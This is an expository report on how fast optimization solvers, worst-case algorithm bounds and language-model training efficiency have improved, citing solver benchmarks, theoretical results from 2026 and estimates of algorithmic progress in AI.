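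For the software comparison, they ran every solver on the modern computer. The LPs came mostly from public benchmarks and the MILPs from three editions of MIPLIB, a public problem library. They excluded problems solved too quickly to time and MILPs that no new solver could finish in six hours, which left 60 LPs and 339 MILPs. Both old and new solvers could solve 56 of the LPs within 24 hours, but only 105 of the MILPs, and they calculated the speedup factors from these problems alone.

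To average the results, they used the shifted geometric mean. For $n$ running times $t_i$ in seconds, with a shift of one second, it is

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}(t_i + 1)\right)^{1/n} - 1$$

A geometric mean keeps a few huge gains from dominating. If a solver becomes 100 times faster on one problem and stays the same on another, the geometric mean of the speedups is 10, while the ordinary average is 50.5. The added second limits the effect of differences between very short times.

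| | Factor, about 2001–2020 | Yearly rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20 | 16% | 4.6 years |
| LP software | 9 | 12% | 6.3 years |
| MILP software | 50 | 22% | 3.5 years |

Software contributed 42% of the progress in LP and 57% in MILP, measured in doublings. Some of the software gain came from adapting to newer hardware, since the new solvers could use eight cores and most of the old ones could use only one. Multicore support counts as a software gain on the modern computer, but it would have given no speedup on a single-core Pentium III.

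### Why 22% a year and not 100%

Yearly doubling would have made MILP software about a million times faster over those 20 years, rather than 50 times. Koch and colleagues also list two studies of CPLEX that help explain the gap, one by Bixby and co-authors covering 1997 to 2002 and one by Tobias Achterberg and Roland Wunderling covering 2002 to 2012.

| Comparison | Years | Speedup factor | Yearly rate |
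|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby, twelve versions multiplied | 1991–2007 | 29,000 | 90% |
| Lodi, first version against last | 1991–2007 | 68 | 30% |
| Bixby and co-authors | 1997–2002 | 12 | 64% |
| Achterberg and Wunderling | 2002–2012 | 4.7 | 17% |
| Koch and colleagues | about 2001–2020 | 50 | 22% |

The first three periods include the 1998 jump, but the last two do not. The rate is around 20% a year when calculated without that jump and without multiplying together the speedups from successive versions.

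Scoring can change the result even more than the choice of years. A common rule counts an unsolved problem as ten times the time limit, and some testers use 100 times. Koch and colleagues applied such rules to their own MIPLIB 2017 runs:

| Time limit | Unsolved counts as the limit | As 10 times the limit | As 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

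The same solvers on the same problems can therefore appear to have improved by a factor of 37 or 8,125. Gurobi uses the tenfold penalty for its advertised 92-fold improvement in MILP since version 1.1, which it measured on one four-core machine and only on models in its slowest group.

Gurobi's recent versions have brought smaller gains than its early ones. By Bixby's figures, each new version from 2009 to 2016 was between 1.3 and 2.5 times as fast as the last. Gurobi's *Global MINLP Optimality, Plus More Performance Improvements* reports that version 12 improved MILP speed by 13%, and its *More Speed, More Ways to Solve* reports an 8% improvement for version 13. On models that take more than 100 seconds, the gains were 19% and 16%. Gurobi (2026) announced version 14 in November and promised marked performance improvements.

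### From unsolvable to solved in seconds

Koch and colleagues think their averages considerably understate the progress in algorithms. The factor of 50 leaves out 149 of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 problems, which no old solver could solve within a day on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for these and finished 123 of them in under ten minutes.

Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives 830. They call this figure misleading because a longer time limit would raise it. But every old run lasted more than a day, so the average speedup on those 149 problems must be at least 830. The factor of 50 is close to an old-task measure, and the new-task measure is at least 17 times larger, even though both come from the same computer.

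More computing would have been a poor substitute for the newer software. With 24 hours instead of two, the old solvers solved only 14 more problems. The newer solvers search far less. On a problem called bell5, the number of branches fell from 687,056 to 915. The new solvers finished 25 of the 339 MILPs without branching, compared with two for the old ones, as in the oven example with the cutting plane.

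When a user has a deadline, a moderate speedup can determine whether a solver finds a good answer or none at all. ZIB's slides include a dispatching problem that needs a plan within 15 seconds. The 1997 version of CPLEX found no workable plan in that time, while the 2003 version found plans within about 10% of the best possible.

The choice of problems favours the new solvers, though. The MIPLIB 2017 benchmark includes only problems that at least one solver of the time could solve within four hours. Developers have also tuned their programs on MIPLIB for years. And solvers have made little progress on some problems. Five from the 2003 edition were still unsolved when Koch and colleagues wrote, despite a lot of work on them.

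### Slow years for linear programming

In his 2017 talk, Bixby said that LP algorithms had made little progress since 2004. By 2022 he had partly revised this view. He still saw no significant gains between 2004 and about 2015, but estimated that simplex methods had since improved about threefold on large models. In November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for LP, a theoretical advance that came too late for any of the measurements here.

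The ninefold gain that Koch and colleagues measured doesn't contradict him as much as it seems to. They found that a given algorithm in a given product often hadn't become any faster, but the fastest option available to users in 2020 was better than before, and was often a barrier method running on several cores. In their view the biggest change in LP was the switch to 64-bit computing, which gave solvers enough memory for much larger models.

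Gurobi's own tests show a 44-fold LP speedup since version 1.1, but this figure again covers only slow models and uses the tenfold penalty. Versions 1 to 4 also ran only dual simplex by default, while later versions run several LP algorithms at once.

Slow LPs limit integer programming too. Bixby estimated that they block progress on about 2% of real-world MILPs. In one scheduling model, the first LP took 18 hours, and the solver needed 92 days to explore 1,710 branches.

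### A method that needs graphics processors

Simplex is hard to split across many cores because each move depends on the one before. A different family of methods, of which primal-dual hybrid gradient (PDHG) is the best known, suits GPUs much better. In the oven example, PDHG starts by guessing the number of each type of oven and a price for each unit of money and space. It raises the number of any type that earns more than its resources cost at those prices, and lowers the number of any that earns less. Then it raises the price of any resource the plan overuses and lowers the price of any it leaves spare. After many rounds, the plan settles at (3, 1.5), with prices of 0.75 for money and 0.5 for space.

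Almost all the work in a round is multiplying a large matrix, mostly zeros, by a vector. GPUs do this quickly, and the method never has to solve the large systems of equations that barrier methods do. The drawback is that it needs many rounds. Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2021) made the method practical for LP with the solver PDLP. On 383 test problems, PDLP cut the average time 6.3-fold compared with SCS, an earlier solver of a similar kind, and reduced the number of unsolved problems from 227 to 49.

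Some improvements in PDHG do not depend on GPUs. Slides on the website of JuMP, an open-source modelling language, show an example in which the plain method takes 17,680 iterations. Rescaling the problem reduces this to 1,680, and restarting the method at well-chosen moments reduces it to 440.

Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University runs the main public benchmarks. The results in Mittelmann, in *Latest Progress in Optimization Software*, cover 65 LPs, on an Intel CPU (an ordinary processor) or an NVIDIA H100 GPU:

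| Solver | Runs on | Average time in seconds | Solved, out of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiGHS (open source) | CPU | 556 | 49 |
| PDLP | CPU | 421 | 50 |
| COPT | CPU | 25.3 | 65 |
| cuPDLPx (a successor of PDLP) | GPU | 41.1 | 61 |
| cuOpt (NVIDIA) | GPU | 22.4 | 62 |
| COPT | GPU | 21.2 | 64 |

PDLP and its successor are a clear case of adaptation to hardware. On a CPU, PDLP takes about 17 times as long as COPT, so it would not help someone without a GPU on most problems like these. On a GPU, its successor comes within a factor of two of COPT's CPU version.

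In this test's January 2026 results on *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*, the GPU solver cuOpt came first, with only a small lead over the best CPU solver, COPT, which took 46% longer. Using the fastest solver for each problem would have taken less than a third of cuOpt's time, so different methods are still fastest on different problems. Several of the solvers with the longest records are missing from these tables. Mittelmann explains in *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* that the makers of CPLEX and Xpress had their results removed after a dispute in 2018, and that Gurobi withdrew in 2024.

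Advertising for GPU solvers has the same weakness as the 43,000-fold claim. NVIDIA promotes cuOpt as more than 5,000 times faster than CPU solvers, but for its newer GPU barrier method it reports an average speedup of just over twofold against a popular commercial CPU solver on large LPs. *GPU Implementation of Second-Order Linear and Nonlinear Programming Solvers* (Montoison, Pacaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how barrier methods could move to GPUs only after programmers had written fast GPU code for solving systems of equations whose coefficients are mostly zero.

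The case for the new methods is strongest for very large problems. Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, solved an LP with 1.185 billion variables on eight GPUs by splitting the data so that no single machine had to hold all of it.

Integer programs have gained much less from GPUs. Touretzky, Luce and colleagues of Gurobi say most LPs and MILPs still run faster with simplex or barrier methods. Branch-and-bound solves thousands of LPs, each differing from an earlier one by a single bound, and simplex can start from the earlier solution. PDHG also stops before reaching an exact corner of the feasible region, so the solver has to add a crossover step, which many GPU benchmarks exclude from their timings. For now, the Gurobi team recommends GPUs only for MILPs that spend most of their solving time on the first LP.

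## Worst-case theory and how much improvement is left

Researchers have run old and new programs side by side for only a few kinds of software. Theory covers many more, because researchers can work out how many steps an algorithm needs without running it. They usually derive a worst-case bound, a formula for how the number of steps grows with the problem's size, $n$, on the least favourable input. With a bound of $n^2$, doubling the problem's size roughly quadruples the number of steps. For some problems, researchers have also proved that no algorithm can beat a certain bound, which shows how much improvement is left.

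### Turning a bound into a yearly rate

The claim in *Designing a Digital Future* that better algorithms had often outpaced faster processors was based only on linear solvers. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) checked it against a much wider sample. They took important problems from 57 textbooks, searched more than 1,137 research papers for algorithms that solve them, and grouped the algorithms into 113 families, one per problem. The family for sorting a list by comparing its items, for example, has 18 algorithms. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered its family's worst-case bound, which happened an average of 1.44 times per family.

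With steps standing in for computing, the speedup factor at size $n$, spread over $t$ years, gives a yearly rate of

$$\left(\frac{\text{steps}_{\text{old}}(n)}{\text{steps}_{\text{new}}(n)}\right)^{1/t} - 1$$

Suppose a family's first algorithm takes $n^2$ steps, and the best one 40 years later takes $n \log n$. For a million items, $n^2$ is a trillion. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so the new algorithm takes 20 million steps and the speedup factor is 50,000. The 40th root of 50,000 is 1.31, or 31% a year. Other sizes give very different rates for the same discovery:

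| Items | Old steps | New steps | Speedup factor | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 | 12% |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 | 31% |
| 1 billion | 10^18 | 30 billion | 33 million | 54% |

Old-task and new-task measures differ for the same reason, even on one computer. A machine that can take a billion steps handles about 32,000 items with the old algorithm and 40 million with the new one. The new algorithm is about 2,100 times faster at the first size and 1.6 million times faster at the second, but the larger speedup matters only to someone who has 40 million items.

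### Families that barely improved

Sherry and Thompson calculated yearly rates for 110 families and compared them with the growth of processor performance from 1978 to 2017:

| Problem size | Families that outpaced hardware | Median family's yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Just under half the algorithm families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. In the fast-improving families, the first algorithm took exponential time, meaning that each extra item multiplied the number of steps, and a later one took polynomial time, meaning that the steps grew no faster than a fixed power of the number of items. The median family improved faster than hardware only once problems reached about a trillion items.

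The comparison also depends on the period. Hardware must have improved by more than 28% a year in their data, but Koch and colleagues measured about 16% a year for 2001–2020.

Yearly averages hide how unevenly the improvements came. One family of algorithms finds the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first algorithm, in 1977, took $n^3$ steps. By 1982 there was one that took $n$ steps, a trillionfold improvement for a list of a million numbers. This averages 93% a year from 1977 to 2019, but the bound could not improve after 1982 because any algorithm has to read all $n$ numbers.

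The finding that nearly half the families stagnated probably understates progress in practical software. Sherry and Thompson counted a change from one exponential bound to another as no improvement, because large problems remain impossible in the worst case. By that rule, none of the progress in the SAT Museum would count. They also left out approximate methods, and didn't count using less memory or spreading the same work over several processors as improvements.

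Bounds also ignore constant factors. Counting sort, which tallies how often each value occurs, makes four passes over its data, but its $4n$ steps count as $n$. If better bounds usually came with larger constants, the calculated speedups would be too high. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the actual step counts for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families and found nearly the same improvements. This is reassuring for typical textbook algorithms, but less so for the most complicated ones, whose steps are harder to count and whose constants are more likely to be large.

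### Proved limits and conjectured ones

In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families known by then, and the share fell in later decades. Good ideas may have become harder to find, or many algorithms may already have been as good as possible. A lower bound, a proof that every algorithm for a problem needs at least a certain number of steps, can distinguish between these explanations.

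Comparison sorting has a simple one. Three items can be in six different orders. Each comparison has two outcomes, so two comparisons can distinguish only four orders, and sorting three items sometimes takes three comparisons. In general, $n$ items have $n!$ possible orders, so an algorithm that makes $k$ comparisons needs

$$2^k \ge n!$$

Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones, never needs more than 19 million, so no other comparison-based method can reduce its worst-case count by more than about 2.5%. A sorting program can still get faster by using memory better, or by avoiding comparisons altogether, as counting sort does.

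Liu (2021) collected lower bounds for Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families and found that over three-quarters were already very close to optimal, while a few still had large gaps. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025) cites a figure for the same set of problems: 64% of the algorithms match their lower bound exactly in growth rate. So progress has slowed since the 1970s at least partly because many algorithms are already at or near their limits. More researchers could not improve the growth rate of algorithms that match their bounds, though they could still reduce constants or find methods that do better on typical inputs.

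Nobody has proved a useful limit for SAT, so theorists relied on a 1999 conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT, in which each clause has three literals, needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for $n$ variables and some fixed $c$ above zero. In October 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm. Anthropic followed with a proof by an internal Claude model in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) points out that the many other hardness results that assumed the hypothesis may still be true, but have lost their support.

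Other bounds were broken the same autumn. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists an algorithm that multiplies whole numbers in fewer than $n \log n$ steps, which many theorists had thought impossible. Proved lower bounds like the one for sorting can't be overturned this way, but a conjectured limit is weak evidence that a field has no room left for improvement.

### Better bounds without faster programs

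The new SAT algorithm is an extreme case of a better bound with no practical benefit. Its running time is roughly

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

where the $O$ hides a constant factor. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, but only just. If the hidden constant were 1, the exponent would be about $0.97n$ for a million variables, and still $0.66n$ for $10^{30}$ variables.

Stefan Szeider, who helped run the Time Leap Challenge, calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that the version of the algorithm with the best bound tries every assignment whenever the formula has fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any formula that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm is therefore exhaustive search, which is far slower than the solvers of the 1990s.

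The new 3-SAT bound doesn't help with every hard problem, even in theory. According to Computational Complexity, translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the bound to be useful. The same is true of Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Another paper on Fortnow's list improves Subset Sum directly, from about $2^{0.5n}$ steps to $2^{0.49n}$. For 100 numbers, that halves the number of steps, ignoring constant factors.

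In matrix multiplication, a lot of money could depend on the constant factors. The schoolbook method takes about $N^3$ steps for two matrices with $N$ rows and columns, and Fortnow lists an OpenAI paper that reduces the exponent to at most 9/4. Ignoring constant factors, that means a thousand times fewer steps for matrices with 10,000 rows. But Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation of the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm or its successors, which had already lowered the exponent, because their const
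factors are so large. A practical algorithm with the new exponent would be very valuable, since most of the computing in neural networks is matrix multiplication.

Practical programs have also improved a great deal without better bounds. MILP solvers became about 50 times faster between 2001 and 2020, although integer programming remained exponential in the worst case. Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that some linear programs force common versions of the simplex method to visit an exponential number of corners, but companies kept using it because it is fast on the problems they have.

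Programmers found that the simplex method was fast before theorists could explain why, and theorists have been catching up. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) describes a 2001 result by Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng, who proved that a little randomness in a problem is enough to keep the method's running time polynomial. In a March 2026 talk, *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice*, the mathematician Sophie Huiberts still described the method as much faster than theory could explain. Her newer guarantees use assumptions taken from the manuals of real solvers.

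### The linear programming results of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released solutions to what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization. One solution is a new algorithm for linear programming, and the other shows that a certain kind of algorithm cannot always be fast.

The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning that the limit on its arithmetic operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Theorists had known since Leonid Khachiyan's 1979 work on the ellipsoid method that LP takes only polynomial time, but that guarantee also depended on the number of digits in the data. In the bakery example, pricing the ovens to the penny instead of the nearest thousand pounds would raise the limit on the number of operations as well as make each one longer. Whether a strongly polynomial algorithm for LP existed was the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's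 list of open mathematical problems. OpenAI answers yes in a 58-page paper, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*.

A faster way to solve LPs would matter for scheduling, logistics and finance, as Faisal notes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one. Practical solvers round their numbers to about 16 significant digits, so the theorem removes a dependence on the number of digits that probably wasn't slowing them down. Earlier worst-case guarantees have only sometimes led to good software. The ellipsoid method had a better worst-case bound than simplex but was too slow to replace it. Interior-point methods also came with a polynomial guarantee, and they became one of the standard ways to solve large LPs. Someone will have to program the new algorithm and time it on real models to find out whether it is fast in practice.

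The second result concerns the distance between corners. In the bakery's four-sided region, getting from (0, 0) to (3, 1.5) along the edges takes two steps. No two corners are further apart, so the region's diameter is 2. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter is never more than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions, here 4 − 2 = 2. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5%. That left the weaker polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which proposed that the diameter is never more than some polynomial in the numbers of sides and dimensions.

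OpenAI's model also disproved this, by constructing shapes whose diameters grow faster than any polynomial. Even the shortest route between some corners of these shapes takes more than a polynomial number of steps, so a simplex method that moves only from one exact corner to the next cannot have a polynomial worst-case bound, whatever rule it uses to choose the next corner.

In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts considers the practical relevance limited. The smallest shape in the construction has $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions. More importantly, real simplex programs don't follow the textbook method. They often shift the limits of a problem slightly, which is called perturbation. Huiberts and her colleagues had already proved that a simplex method with perturbation runs in polynomial time, and she concludes that perturbation now provably speeds up the simplex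 method. Solvers have used perturbation for years, so the new theorem helps explain their speed but doesn't make them faster.

Both results are nevertheless strong evidence of what AI labour can do in theoretical work. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading an open online collaboration in 2010 that failed to settle the Hirsch problem. The November release also settled a conjecture in combinatorics that was the subject of a second collaboration he had led. Human researchers had failed to solve the two main problems for decades, though they were still making progress on related questions. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026), from February, limits the distance between corners when the route may also cut through the interior in certain directions.

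However, a solved conjecture can't be converted into a speedup factor. OpenAI also has not disclosed how much computing the work took, so it is impossible to say how many such results a fixed stock of chips could produce in a year.

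## Training neural networks with less computing

By most estimates, AI software has improved much faster than solvers or chess engines. One recent estimate is that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. LP and MILP solvers improved by 12% and 22% a year between 2001 and 2020. The evidence for AI is weaker, however. Anyone with an old solver can rerun it cheaply, but few researchers could afford to train a large model with ten-year-old methods for comparison. Most estimates therefore come from comparing models that companies had already released.

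### Estimates since 2012

For a trained model, the speedup factor compares only the computing used in training runs that reach the same score. It excludes the computing developers use to run the finished models and to do the experiments that led to them.

Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that by 2019, developers could train an image classifier to match AlexNet, from 2012, with 44 times less computing. Efficiency therefore rose 72% a year, doubling about every 15 months. They compared this result with Grace's survey of older fields and concluded that software and hardware progress can be of similar size.

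Language models appear to have improved faster. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), puts many tests on one scale, so that it can compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI lists these estimates beside others by Parker Whitfill and colleagues and by Aaron Scher:

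| Estimate | Yearly speedup factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| The same paper, direct observation | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| The same paper, simple regression | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Scher, 2025, overall guess | 20 | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are very wide because there is little data. One method picks a level of ability, finds successive models that reached it with less computing, and measures how quickly the required computing falls. With only a few models at each level, a single pair can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training computing. At that pace, software would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

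The other method fits a statistical model to computing, ability and release date. The 2024 estimate assumed that software quality depended only on the date, which means that every company had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated yearly growth as much as nine times the true rate, or bias it downward.

One check comes from the open model gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training computing as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Comparing its score with those of other GPT models suggests that training efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. The Epoch AI essay's best guess, which includes training after the first stage, is about tenfold a year. Its 80% range runs from 2 to 50, so the evidence supports little more precision than "several times a year."

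### Why the rate is so much higher than for solvers

A sixfold yearly gain is a doubling about every four and a half months, compared with every three and a half years for MILP solvers. Part of this gap comes from the choice of test problems. The 22% yearly gain for MILP excludes problems that the old solvers couldn't finish. On those, the speedup was at least 830-fold, or 40% a year, which is still far below 500%.

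The age of the field also matters. MILP solvers made their tenfold jump in 1998, before the 2001–2020 comparison began, whereas the estimates for language models cover the period of their own jump, the switch to a design called the Transformer.

Investment has also grown far faster in AI. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. No maker of solvers has had a research budget that grew like that. If progress depends on effort, AI's high rate of progress is partly a result of this growth, and it would be a mistake to expect the same rate from a constant budget.

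Training data is another source of gains that solvers don't have. Developers now filter their text heavily and generate much of it with other models. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of the computing used to train the larger model. That is a speedup factor of more than 30, not counting the computing that trained the larger model. On a fixed stock of hardware, distillation would greatly reduce the computing needed for existing abilities and free the rest for other uses, but it would not by itself produce a model better than the best existing one.

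Finally, some measures capture much more progress than others. Kaplan pointed out that pretraining loss misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost identical loss, but their scores on Anthropic's internal index of abilities rose from 130 to about 140. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied open-weight reasoning models. Among those with equally good pretraining, scores on a broad index of abilities rose about half as fast as at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models.

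But the later stages can increase the computing needed to run a model. Ho and a co-author estimated that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained as much as they would have from ten times the pretraining. These models use far more computing for each answer, however. Training-efficiency figures leave out this extra computing, which matters if the same fixed stock of chips has to both train and run the models.

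### Improvements that need large training runs

Some changes to a neural network help about equally at any size, while others, called compute-dependent improvements, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If most past gains came from compute-dependent improvements, part of the software progress researchers have measured happened only because companies kept buying more computing.

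*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) describes an early attempt to tell the two kinds apart. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago trained a version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, reduced from 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to about 165 million. They switched changes on and off and measured how much computing each one saved at equal loss.

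Three changes classed as compute-independent together reduced the computing needed for training by a factor of about 3.5. Layer normalization keeps the network's internal values in a steady range, rotary embeddings encode each word's position, and FlashAttention organizes part of the calculation so that the chip moves less data. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, gave no training benefit at this model size, although developers of much larger models have found it very useful. Josephson estimates the gain from the Transformer at 10 to 50 times at large scale and suggests that compute-dependent changes account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

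The experiment is too small to support the 99% figure. The team tested only one size of model, so they could not measure whether any gain grew with size, and they classified changes partly by whether they appeared in large models in the published literature. The 3.5 figure is still useful because it measures how much a few well-known changes helped someone with very little computing.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared Transformers with the LSTM, the leading design before 2017, at several sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier words, while a Transformer can use every earlier word directly. The researchers subtracted an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid from each model's loss.

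What remains of the loss typically falls as a power of the training computing $C$. If it falls as $C^{-\alpha}$ with the old method and as $C^{-\beta}$ with the new one, the speedup factor is

$$S(C) = k\,C^{\beta/\alpha - 1}$$

where $k$ is a constant and $C$ is the computing the new method uses. With equal exponents, the factor is the same at every size. If $\beta$ is 25% larger than $\alpha$, a method that saves tenfold today will save a hundredfold once training runs are 10,000 times as large, without anyone having another idea.

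Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew when the target was harder. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most of the smaller changes had little effect on how quickly models improved with size. When the team removed four later refinements from a modern Transformer, including rotary embeddings and a newer kind of normalization, the model became less efficient but improved with size at almost the same rate.

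They identified one more compute-dependent change, in how to divide a training budget between a bigger network and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised growing the network faster than the text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, an approach that became known as Chinchilla scaling after one of their models. The two methods give similar splits for small models and increasingly different ones for larger models.

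Extending these trends to the computing that notable models used in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, gives the following breakdown:

| Change | Speedup factor | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else in the analysis | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

For someone limited to 10^16 operations, they estimate that the total gain could have been as little as 20 times. Over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, that is about 31% a year, not so different from the rate for MILP solvers. Adding published estimates for better data and better ways of splitting text into units raises their total for very small models only to about 76 times, or 48% a year. Much of the apparent gap between AI and older software therefore disappears when computing is held fixed at a small amount.

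These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, so the team extended the curves by a factor of more than 100,000, and a small error in an exponent would change the result greatly. They also assumed that developers followed the 2020 advice until 2022, which is unknown for many models. LSTMs might have done better with settings tuned for every size. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is good, but the evidence that 88% of all progress came from two changes is much weaker.

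When the benefit of a new method depends on the amount of computing used, the measured rate of progress also depends on the old method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each word uses only part of the network. As these models grow, their advantage over LSTMs rises by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two, so the second comparison shows no improvement in software over time.

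### What a fixed amount of computing would change

If most gains appear only at larger scale, a limit on computing would stop old improvements from becoming more valuable, since nobody could train larger models with them. It would also make new ones harder to find, because a change that looks useless in a small experiment may be excellent in a large one. For both reasons, Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on computing to slow algorithmic progress substantially.

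An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough computing power to make use of them. The usual model instead multiplies the quality of the algorithms by the amount of computing used in training to get capability, so better algorithms always help. In the extreme case, automated researchers could invent far better methods and gain almost nothing until they had more computing power.

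If the compute stock were frozen, however, companies could still train models at the scale they had already reached, rather than at 10^16 operations, and would keep the Transformer's full advantage at that scale. They could also adopt any new method that improves training at that scale. It is unknown how many such methods remain, and the experiments on tiny models can't be used to find out.

How much the usual estimates overstate progress depends on how the comparison is made. Training runs for notable models grew about fourfold a year over the period Gundlach's record covers. Davidson suspects that the tenfold yearly gains rumoured inside AI companies come from comparing each model with the previous year's methods. Such figures would need only a small correction for extra scale, as in his example of the 2025 and 2026 models. His argument is a good one for recent figures if companies do measure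 progress that way, but they haven't published the data needed to confirm this.

Josephson and Davidson also disagree about how much computing researchers need to find new methods. Davidson argues that researchers can often predict from smaller experiments what will work at full size, and that progress has not slowed even though the number of frontier-scale runs has fallen. Josephson answers that these "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced GPUs, far more than researchers had a few years ago. If he is right, freezing computing at today's level would still allow many informative experiments, but cutting it deeply would not.

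DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, gives some support to both sides. DeepSeek had limited access to the best chips and trained the model in 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Better methods made up for a lot of missing hardware. But Josephson notes that the most important of these methods, such as mixture of experts, work best at large scale, and a run of 2.8 million GPU-hours is large by ordinary standards.

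### Frontier models under 10^26 operations

In December 2026, Anthropic published the strongest evidence that AI developers do not need ever larger training runs. Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any single run, even if it did not limit the speed of its research.

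The same essay gives Anthropic's pretraining losses, which had barely moved for a while and then fell quickly:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

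OpenAI's losses have also fallen faster. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates that they have fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as in 2022–2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Improvement on broad tests has not sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

These figures can't be turned into a speedup factor without knowing how much computing each model used, which Anthropic hasn't published. The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations. He suspects that some of the smaller ones learned partly from a larger model, in which case their own training would understate the total computing needed to produce them. According to a clarification that backslashN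 cites, the limit includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic has not simply moved the work to a stage it doesn't count.

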